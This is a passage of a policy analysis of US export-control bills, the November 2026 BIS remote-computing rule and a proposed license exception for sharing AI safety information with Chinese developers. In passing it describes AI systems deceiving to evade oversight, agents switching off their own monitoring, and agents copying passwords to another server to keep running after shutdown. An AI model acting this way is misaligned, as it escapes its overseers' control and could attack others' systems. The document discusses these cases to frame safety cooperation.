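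## Extending export authority to AI systems and remote access

The nuclear export rules cover advice as well as equipment, whereas the EAR deal mainly with the transfer of items. The Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the EAR, gives the government power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and over some activities of Americans. A Chinese company that uses an American model or rents American chips over the internet may never receive an item. BIS's old advisory opinions mostly do not treat such use as an export, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted it.

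Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle the question. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026, but some of the language may soon pass as part of the annual defense bill. Meanwhile, BIS has issued a rule on remote computing under its existing powers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the House version in April 2025. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not passed it.

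The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would let Commerce regulate remote access, but would not itself require anyone to get a license. The bill's text in the Congressional Record defines remote access as access to an item by "a foreign person through a network connection" from somewhere other than where the item is. Commerce must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

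These words would cover a Chinese evaluator's use of an American model. They apply to any item under US jurisdiction, including items with no ECCN, so Commerce could require a license for someone in Beijing to query a model on a server in Virginia. Commerce would have to notify two congressional committees before issuing such a rule, but it wouldn't need their approval.

The definition depends on the user's distance from the item and doesn't mention a border, so a Chinese researcher in San Francisco who uses the same server in Virginia would seem to meet it too. Commerce could use this power to restrict foreign staff much as it did in June, but with a stronger legal basis.

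Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the bill, told the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record. The text the House was debating has no such limit and would apply equally to people from other countries, such as Canada.

Baumgartner's description fits a separate Senate bill much better. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December 2025. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only access from outside the United States by governments, organizations and people tied to China and certain other countries. Commerce would have to find that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk", which is harder to show than a potential one. Commerce's authority under the bill would expire after ten years.

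The Senate bill also applies only to "Infrastructure as a Service", the rental of basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. An evaluator who sends questions to a finished model is using the company's software, and since model weights are no longer on the control list either, the bill would probably not affect that evaluator. It could affect an evaluator who rented advanced chips abroad to train a model.

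Neither version contains a general exemption for research or safety. The Senate bill comes closer, because its examples of dangerous uses leave out some protective work. They include training a model for automated hacking but not for "vulnerability reporting or mitigation", and access to offensive cyber tools but not for defending a network.

Another example in the Senate bill, training a model that "evades human control or oversight of automated systems" through deception, has no such limit. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so they can find out whether their tests detect the deception. Doing this at a Chinese laboratory on rented American chips would fit the bill's wording, although Commerce would still have to find a serious risk before it could act.

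The House passed its version of the annual defense bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. That month, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first signaled support for stronger chip restrictions on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

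*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the three measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also target Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, a provision McCormick supports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

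If the final text matches this account, it will restrict computing power but not evaluation methods or incident reports. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the defense package. A company planning to give Chinese evaluators access to a model should check whether the wording on remote access follows the Senate's narrow definition or the House's broad one.

### The ENFORCE Act and Hawley's bill

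The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act would have let BIS require licenses for exporting "covered" AI systems. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced it in May 2024, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Cremean points out that covered systems included those that "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security. Developers can modify most capable general-purpose models in that way, so the definition could have covered many models with ordinary commercial uses.

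The ENFORCE Act would also have let BIS regulate Americans' work with foreign laboratories. For example, Cremean writes, BIS could have required an American laboratory to carry out security checks before collaborating with one linked to the Chinese military. A joint safety project could therefore have faced new conditions even if the partners exchanged only EAR99 methods. The definition of a covered system did not exempt models that researchers build to test safety.

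In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, who had called for Microsoft to close its Beijing lab, proposed the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China. It would also bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI development. It has not become law.

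Hawley's bill would ban joint papers that the EAR now allow. An American laboratory and a Chinese developer can currently study why models deceive their users, exchange drafts and publish the result. Under the bill, the research itself would be illegal, even if they planned to publish it. The main bans apply to AI research in general and make no exception for safety research.

### Bills against extracting American models

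The 2026 bills on distillation target people who use American models without permission. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on April 15 with Representative John Moolenaar. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The full House has not passed it as a separate bill.

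As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The definition also requires that the attacker get around access controls, use false credentials or break terms that forbid such use. The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. Commerce and other agencies would then vote on whether to add those responsible for later attacks to the Entity List. The president could also freeze attackers' property under US control and prohibit transactions in it.

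The bill excludes model training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's "express authorization". A Chinese laboratory that tested an American model by agreement would therefore not be an attacker. Without an agreement, it could be considered one even if its aims were good. For example, it might buy access through a reseller, collect a few thousand examples of the American model admitting mistakes, and use them to make its own model more honest. That would count as improving another model, and the definition makes no exception for safety improvements.

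An evaluation can also look like an attack. Under the bill, officials may infer someone's purpose from the volume and pattern of their questions and from a focus on particular capabilities. A test of hacking ability consists of many similar questions about one capability. A written agreement covering the number of questions, the accounts and the use of the answers would make officials less likely to mistake such a test for an attack.

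The bill would affect safety exchange more after the government named a developer. An Entity List entry would restrict sharing even harmless unpublished methods with that developer, and full sanctions could also prevent payments and other dealings. The bill's exceptions to sanctions cover humanitarian aid, intelligence work and certain international obligations, but not safety research. As of October 2026, BIS had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

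A second bipartisan proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on resisting distillation and bring companies together on cyber defense. Johnson reported on it in October 2026 in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance would not directly restrict exchange with China, but American companies might respond to it by more often blocking unusual users, including evaluators.

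The proposals would affect the main forms of exchange in different ways.

| Proposal | Chinese evaluator's use of an American model | Joint paper | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Could need a license if Commerce wrote a rule | Affected only if a co-author used an American model or server remotely | No direct effect |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate version | Probably unaffected | Affected only if a co-author rented listed chips | No direct effect |
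| ENFORCE Act (expired) | Unclear for use without a copy of the model | Could have faced conditions | Weights could have been affected if BIS also narrowed its exclusion for published software |
| Hawley's bill | Probably prohibited if part of joint research | Prohibited with a Chinese company | Unclear |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Allowed with the owner's permission, unless sanctions apply | Affected only if the partner were listed or sanctioned | No direct effect |

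### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS addressed rented chips in its rule of November 19, 2026, without waiting for Congress. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The requirement also applies if the data center's customers are headquartered in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or are subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

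"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule can count several data centers together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. The rule also covers changes of use, so a Malaysian data center that bought its chips for local customers needs a license if it later starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face possible restrictions on future exports.

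The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS considers them less of a threat. BIS mentions no similar exemption for safety research in its explanation of the rule.

The rule covers chips and their associated software and technology, so it doesn't restrict sharing a paper, an incident report or an unpublished honesty test. It also doesn't turn ordinary use of an American model into an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on remote use but does not "entirely upend" it.

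Most safety experiments would be far below the threshold of 12 million TPP. If an American laboratory and a Chinese developer rented 200 H100s in Malaysia to compare ways of training honest models, they would use about 3.2 million TPP, little more than a quarter of the limit. However, Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest, which suggests that BIS may add together all the computing a data center supplies to Chinese companies. In that case, the experiment would exceed the limit if the data center already supplied 10 million TPP to other Chinese companies.

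The operator or chip supplier would then need the license. The researchers might notice only that the operator had refused their booking or asked who owned the Chinese partner. Keeping the experiment short would not necessarily avoid the license requirement, because TPP measures the chips' speed, not how long anyone uses them.

Having the American laboratory sign the rental contract might not avoid the rule, which covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, including indirectly. If the laboratory ran a very large experiment abroad at the Chinese developer's request and sent back the trained model, BIS could reasonably argue that the computing was for the developer. That would be harder to argue if the laboratory ran the experiment for its own research and later published the findings.

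Using American servers would be safer, because the rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, not when the chips stay in the United States. The laboratory could run the experiment at home and send the results to China, though export controls might still restrict any unpublished technology in them. Buying new chips for a joint project in Malaysia would be more difficult, because the rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it excludes companies headquartered in the United States.

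The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. A safety laboratory could submit a comment asking whether BIS adds Chinese customers together and when it considers an experiment to be "for" a Chinese partner.

### Arguments over broader authority

Huizenga argued for new powers during the House debate by saying that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The argument is strong for chips, because a company that rents enough of them can train the same model as a company that owns them. But renting leaves the American side with more control than selling, because a cloud provider can cut off a renter, while a manufacturer usually can't take back a chip it has sold.

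Supporters of extending controls to models mostly cite distillation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the model theft bill would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by copying American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models, and recommends penalizing those responsible.

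It is hard to test how much of that progress came from distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports the model theft bill, said in the spring that public evidence did not yet show how central distillation was to any laboratory's work. It suggests that the assessments the bill requires could fill this gap. The September advisory added specific accusations, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates.

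Clearer authority might also spare companies another surprise like the June letter. If Congress defined remote access and BIS then wrote a rule, an American laboratory could plan a joint evaluation around that rule. The House version would provide only part of this certainty, because it lets Commerce decide which uses pose a serious risk and does not clearly prevent the department from using letters again.

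Industry's objections are mainly about cost and uncertainty. Just Security reports that industry groups worry about the burden on cloud providers, which would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues that the chip measures would harm the American industry and that Congress should pass the defense bill without them. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current statements about the legality of past data center deals "contestable". Companies that relied on BIS's older opinions therefore have some reason to worry about their past deals.

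Cremean warns that broad controls on models and cloud services could also force universities to get licenses for foreign students, and notes that 83 percent of the doctorates international students earned in 2021 were in science and engineering. The House's definition of remote access makes this concern more plausible, because it could apply to a foreign student on an American campus who logs in to a distant server. Cremean would prefer to control core models and specific dangerous uses and leave access to ordinary applications open. That would help most students and businesses, but not safety evaluators, who usually need access to the core model.

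Civil liberties lawyers have previously objected to export licensing that restricted what people could publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. The same First Amendment argument would be strong against a law that stopped a laboratory from publishing a safety paper with a Chinese co-author, but much weaker against a limit on renting chips.

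Controls on access also affect people in China who want to read or speak freely, because the tools that hide a user's location from a censor can also get around an AI company's geographic restrictions. Under the model theft bill, a service would not count as a provider of fraudulent accounts just because it helps people in China reach the internet "for purposes of freedom of expression". A Chinese safety researcher could use such a service to read an American company's incident reports, but using it to query a blocked model and train another on the answers would still be an extraction attack.

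## Whether the rules should contain an exception for AI safety information

Most of the bills before Congress would add controls, but BIS could also remove some. It has already done so for work on technical standards, the shared specifications that let phones, networks and other products from different companies work together. That change took three rules over five years and is the closest precedent in the EAR for an exception covering AI safety information.

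### How BIS freed work on technical standards

When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei's engineers were working with Americans in many standards bodies. *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (RCR Wireless, 2019) reports that ANSI, which coordinates American standards work, believed open discussions of public information needed no license. Other organizations were less sure, and the article quotes a letter in which standards groups reported that some consortia had suspended Huawei and others had limited it to non-technical activities.

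BIS started with temporary measures. Within a week of listing Huawei, it issued a temporary license that let American companies keep developing 5G standards with Huawei. In August 2019 it added an advisory opinion. The think tank ITIF complained in *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America's Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations* (2020) that the opinion still prohibited many normal standards activities if Huawei took part.

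In June 2020, BIS let companies release some low-level technology to Huawei within standards organizations, and the Commerce Department withdrew the opinion. But the new rule covered only Huawei, so American companies stayed away from organizations with other listed members. The trade group USTelecom said that "in the absence of clear exemption language, companies cannot be expected to participate", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021). That September, BIS had said it had never penalized anyone over standards work.

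A second rule, in September 2022, added software and certain encryption technology. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* notes that the rule also replaced the definition of a "standards organization", which companies had found confusing, with a definition of standards activities. The rule applied to most listed companies but excluded more than 400 that BIS had added to the list since June 2020 under other provisions.

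Six commenters told BIS that the 2022 rule was still discouraging American participation. One expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that listed companies might attend. BIS agreed that the rule was too narrow and replaced it in July 2024. It concluded that losing American participation was a far greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology to listed companies (Federal Register, 2024).

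The 2024 rule puts standards work outside the EAR instead of permitting it under them, so companies no longer have to check who is in the room. The June 2025 text of BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* sets three conditions:

- The company releases the information to develop, revise, interpret, apply or otherwise maintain a standard.
- The information is EAR99, is on the Commerce Control List only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to certain encryption or spacecraft entries.
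- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

There is good evidence that the Huawei listing did harm. *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem* (Chen, 2023) finds that the restrictions reduced American companies' influence on standards relative to Huawei's. A related paper by Chen, *Who steps into the void?*, tracks 67 other companies through 535 meetings of 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks. Companies that could replace either side, or pass information between them, gained influence. No known study measures whether American participation recovered after the later rules of 2022 and 2024.

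### What the exclusion already does for AI safety

The standards exclusion covers more than telecommunications. A standard is any document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes "for common and repeated use", so a protocol for testing AI agents could qualify.

Suppose an American laboratory and a listed Chinese developer are writing a common test of whether agents obey an order to shut down, which they intend to publish. While drafting it, they exchange unpublished findings about which tasks give misleading scores. If the findings are EAR99, this exchange is probably outside the EAR, even though emailing the same findings to the developer for another purpose would need a license.

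The safest place to do this would be an established standards body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies the main ones for AI as IEEE and a joint committee of the international organizations ISO and IEC. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, but BIS considers a standard published if any interested member of the public can buy it. The wording doesn't require a standards body, though a cautious lawyer would probably want one.

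The exclusion also covers private work on a standard that is already public. One commenter described "plugfests", confidential events where competitors test unreleased products against each other, and BIS revised the rule to include work that follows publication. AI developers could hold similar events to check that they apply a published safety test the same way.

An alignment recipe that a laboratory sends to improve one developer's model wouldn't qualify, and neither would most warnings. Commenters asked BIS to include general information sharing about emerging issues, but the definition doesn't mention it. The limits on Americans' support for weapons programs and military intelligence could still apply.

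### Four possible instruments

BIS could write a similar exclusion for safety information, create a license exception, or publish guidance. It could also license one named channel, such as one that a group of American companies uses to send warnings to a particular Chinese safety institute.

| Instrument | Speed | Certainty for companies | Government oversight | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
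| Exclusion from the EAR | Slow to write | High if the definition is clear | Little | BIS must amend the EAR |
| License exception | Slow to write | High for companies that meet the conditions | BIS can require records and reports | BIS can amend it, or override it for one company by letter |
| Guidance or advisory opinion | Weeks or months | Moderate, because it explains the rules without changing them | Little | BIS can withdraw it quickly |
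| License for a named channel | About two months for an average application | High, but only for those named | Strong | BIS can revoke it |

BIS could issue an exclusion or exception quickly. The Export Control Reform Act lets it issue rules without first inviting comments, and the 2024 standards rule took effect the day it was published. BIS spent most of the five years leading up to that rule on earlier versions that were too narrow.

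Companies can't use a license exception to send anything to a party on the Entity List unless that party's entry allows it. Since companies can already share general AI safety methods with most unlisted developers, an exception for safety information would change little unless BIS also amended the Entity List rules.

An exclusion would avoid this problem, but standards work is supposed to end in a public document, which lets outsiders eventually judge whether the exchange was genuine. Much safety information lacks that safeguard, because outsiders could not check an exchange about a weakness too dangerous to publish. Reports to BIS under a license exception could partly replace the public check, which is a good reason to prefer an exception to an exclusion for such material.

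Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that individual enforcement decisions can add up to a policy that nobody chose deliberately, which is a reason to prefer public rules to private letters and licenses. A license for a named channel could also create such a policy if other companies treated its conditions as the law.

As of December 2026, no prominent proposal for an AI safety exception to the EAR is known. The closest proposal concerns antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests an antitrust exemption for sharing AI safety information, based on one for cybersecurity that Congress passed in 2015, and cites a draft by the Law Reform Institute. Such an exemption could protect American companies that warn each other, but it wouldn't authorize exports to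 China.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts what government AI safety institutes might exchange into "No Brainers" to share by default, a "Gray Area" to judge case by case, and "High Trust" material that requires a strong relationship. BIS could take a similar approach by issuing guidance for information that is safe to share by default, writing an exception for urgent warnings, and keeping licenses for the rest.

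### Which safety work rivals could share

Any exception would have to separate safety information from information about capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most direct test of whether this is possible. It rates four areas of safety work on four risks of cooperation: that cooperating advances AI capabilities worldwide, helps a rival catch up, exposes other sensitive information, or gives someone an opportunity to do harm.

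| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

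Protocols, such as safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident, are low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. This usually adds little to anyone's abilities, but designing checks for chips could reveal how the chips work, and a rival could hide a flaw in the checks that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools as open source and paying people to find flaws in them.

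Infrastructure, such as shared computing power, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Evaluations can reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons or hacking, as well as elicitation techniques, which testers use to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

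The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the study doesn't compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. It also doesn't treat alignment training as a separate area, although the introduction uses it to illustrate the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can improve safety and performance at the same time.

The study is still good evidence that some safety work can be separated from capability. Whether it can be depends more on what a company shares than on the name of the research field. A scoring sheet and an elicitation technique may belong to the same evaluation, but the technique is much more likely to improve a competitor's model. An exception for all "safety research" would cover both.

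Protocols and open-source verification tools carry the lowest risk, but they also have the least need for an exception, because companies can usually publish them or develop them under the standards exclusion. An exception would matter most for unpublished evaluations, alignment methods and warnings, where the risk is higher or harder to judge.

### A sample exception

A license exception that tried to draw this line might read as follows.

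An American company may send unpublished AI safety information to a developer in China without a license, even if the developer is on the Entity List, on these conditions:

1. The information helps the developer detect, prevent or correct a serious failure, meaning that a model deceives people, escapes human control, attacks computer systems or helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction.
2. The information is EAR99 and contains no model weights.
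3. The company sends only what the developer needs for this purpose, and takes no payment.
4. The company has good reason to believe that the information won't noticeably improve a model's performance on unrelated tasks.
5. The company doesn't know of any planned military, intelligence or weapons use.
6. The company keeps a copy and reports the transfer to BIS within 30 days.
7. If a failure is causing serious harm or soon could, the company may send a warning that doesn't meet condition 4, but must notify BIS within 48 hours.
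8. This exception doesn't create a license requirement for any other exchange.

Condition 2 resembles the limit in the standards exclusion and keeps out controlled information about pathogens. Condition 7 lets the company act first and notify BIS afterward, unlike the emergency provision for nuclear reactors in part 810.

The exception would mainly affect exchange with listed developers, and with many of their subsidiaries if the Affiliates Rule returns.

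### Three cases

In each of these cases, an American laboratory wants to help a Chinese developer that is on the Entity List.

**An evaluation protocol.** The laboratory wants to share a test of whether agents switch off their own monitoring. The instructions, scoring guide and 50 secret tasks would probably all meet the conditions. To make sure the test doesn't underestimate agents, the laboratory also uses a set of prompts that makes them much better at long tasks. These prompts would fail condition 4 because the developer could add them to its products.

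Leaving out the prompts would make the test less reliable, since a model might pass only because it could not find the monitoring. The laboratory could instead run the full test itself and report only the score, or apply for a license to share the prompts.

An alignment method can also make a model more useful. The laboratory has a training recipe that teaches agents to admit when they have failed. In the laboratory's own tests, agents trained this way admit 95 percent of their failures, up from 60 percent. They also complete 58 percent of programming tasks, up from 50 percent, apparently because noticing a failure leads them to try again.

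The sample exception wouldn't cover this recipe, because it noticeably improves the model's programming. Supporters of exchange could object that the condition excludes the recipe because it works well. BIS could instead allow methods whose safety benefit outweighs the gain in capability, but there is no agreed way to compare a 35-point gain in honesty with an eight-point gain in programming. The recipe might also affect the Chinese model differently, and the laboratory couldn't find out without sending it.

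Hoefer distinguishes between restricting any sensitive capability and restricting only information that gives a rival something it couldn't get elsewhere. If Chinese developers could already get the same gain in programming from published methods, the recipe would add little to what they can do. An exception based on the second approach would allow more alignment work, but BIS would need experts who knew what Chinese developers could already do. Without them, the laboratory would have to publish the recipe or apply for a license that BIS would probably refuse.

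The laboratory discovers that agents built with a popular open-source tool can copy their passwords to another server and keep running after their operator shuts them down. It wants to warn the Chinese developer, which uses the same tool, by sending a description of the failure, the instructions that trigger it and a temporary fix.

This is the strongest case for an exception because the warning is specific and an agent that escaped in China could attack computers anywhere. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure doesn't lift the license requirement for listed companies, but the sample exception would. Condition 7 would let the laboratory send the fix even if it made the tool work better in general.

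The exception wouldn't cover every urgent warning. Prompts that made models explain how to produce a listed pathogen might contain controlled information and fail condition 2, in which case the laboratory would still need a license to send them.

### Objections and replies

Companies might relabel ordinary capability work as safety work to qualify for an exception. For example, a seller could try to describe a set of programming exercises as a test of honesty. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories already buy training data from American companies, and argues that the government should use existing law to stop the sales.

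The ban on payment would remove most of the incentive to do this, and BIS could check the reports. American developers also have little reason to give a competitor useful methods for free. These safeguards wouldn't stop someone determined to help a Chinese laboratory, because BIS can't retrieve information once the laboratory has it. That is a reason to start with warnings and leave training recipes for later.

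The Chinese military might benefit too, since an army also wants agents that report their failures. The American company could check the developer's known customers, but not everyone who later uses the model. BIS accepted a similar risk in 2024, when it opened standards work to military users as well as listed companies. But BIS expected American industry to gain influence in return, while the main benefit of a safety exception would be fewer accidents. That benefit is easy to see for a warning about an agent that could escape onto the internet, but the objection to an exception is much stronger for a general improvement in reliability.

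China might also share nothing in return. On October 16, 2026, it proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a Chinese developer might be free to receive an American method but need its own government's permission to send one. The draft would exempt access through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model remotely. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the two governments were making progress on the incident channel.

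*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. On that reasoning, Washington shouldn't make it easier to share valuable methods without getting something in return. BIS could exempt methods only if China adopts a matching exemption, much as the two countries have matched their suspensions of other export controls. Holding back warnings would make less sense, because Americans benefit when a Chinese developer fixes an agent that could attack their systems. Excluding Chinese companies can also deprive Americans of information. In the standards debate, one commenter told BIS that listed companies might not disclose the security flaws they found.

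Lawyers might also read a narrow exception as a sign that everything outside it is forbidden. The history of the standards rules supports this concern. In 2019, ANSI thought that open standards work needed no license. After BIS wrote an exemption for Huawei alone, companies waited for similar wording before they would work with other listed members.

Condition 8 is meant to prevent this, but a single sentence may not persuade a cautious lawyer. BIS could accompany the exception with guidance that gives examples of exchanges that need no license, such as sending a harmless grading rubric to an unlisted developer with no known military links. It could also publish the guidance first, so that companies learn what they may already share before they see the exception's conditions.
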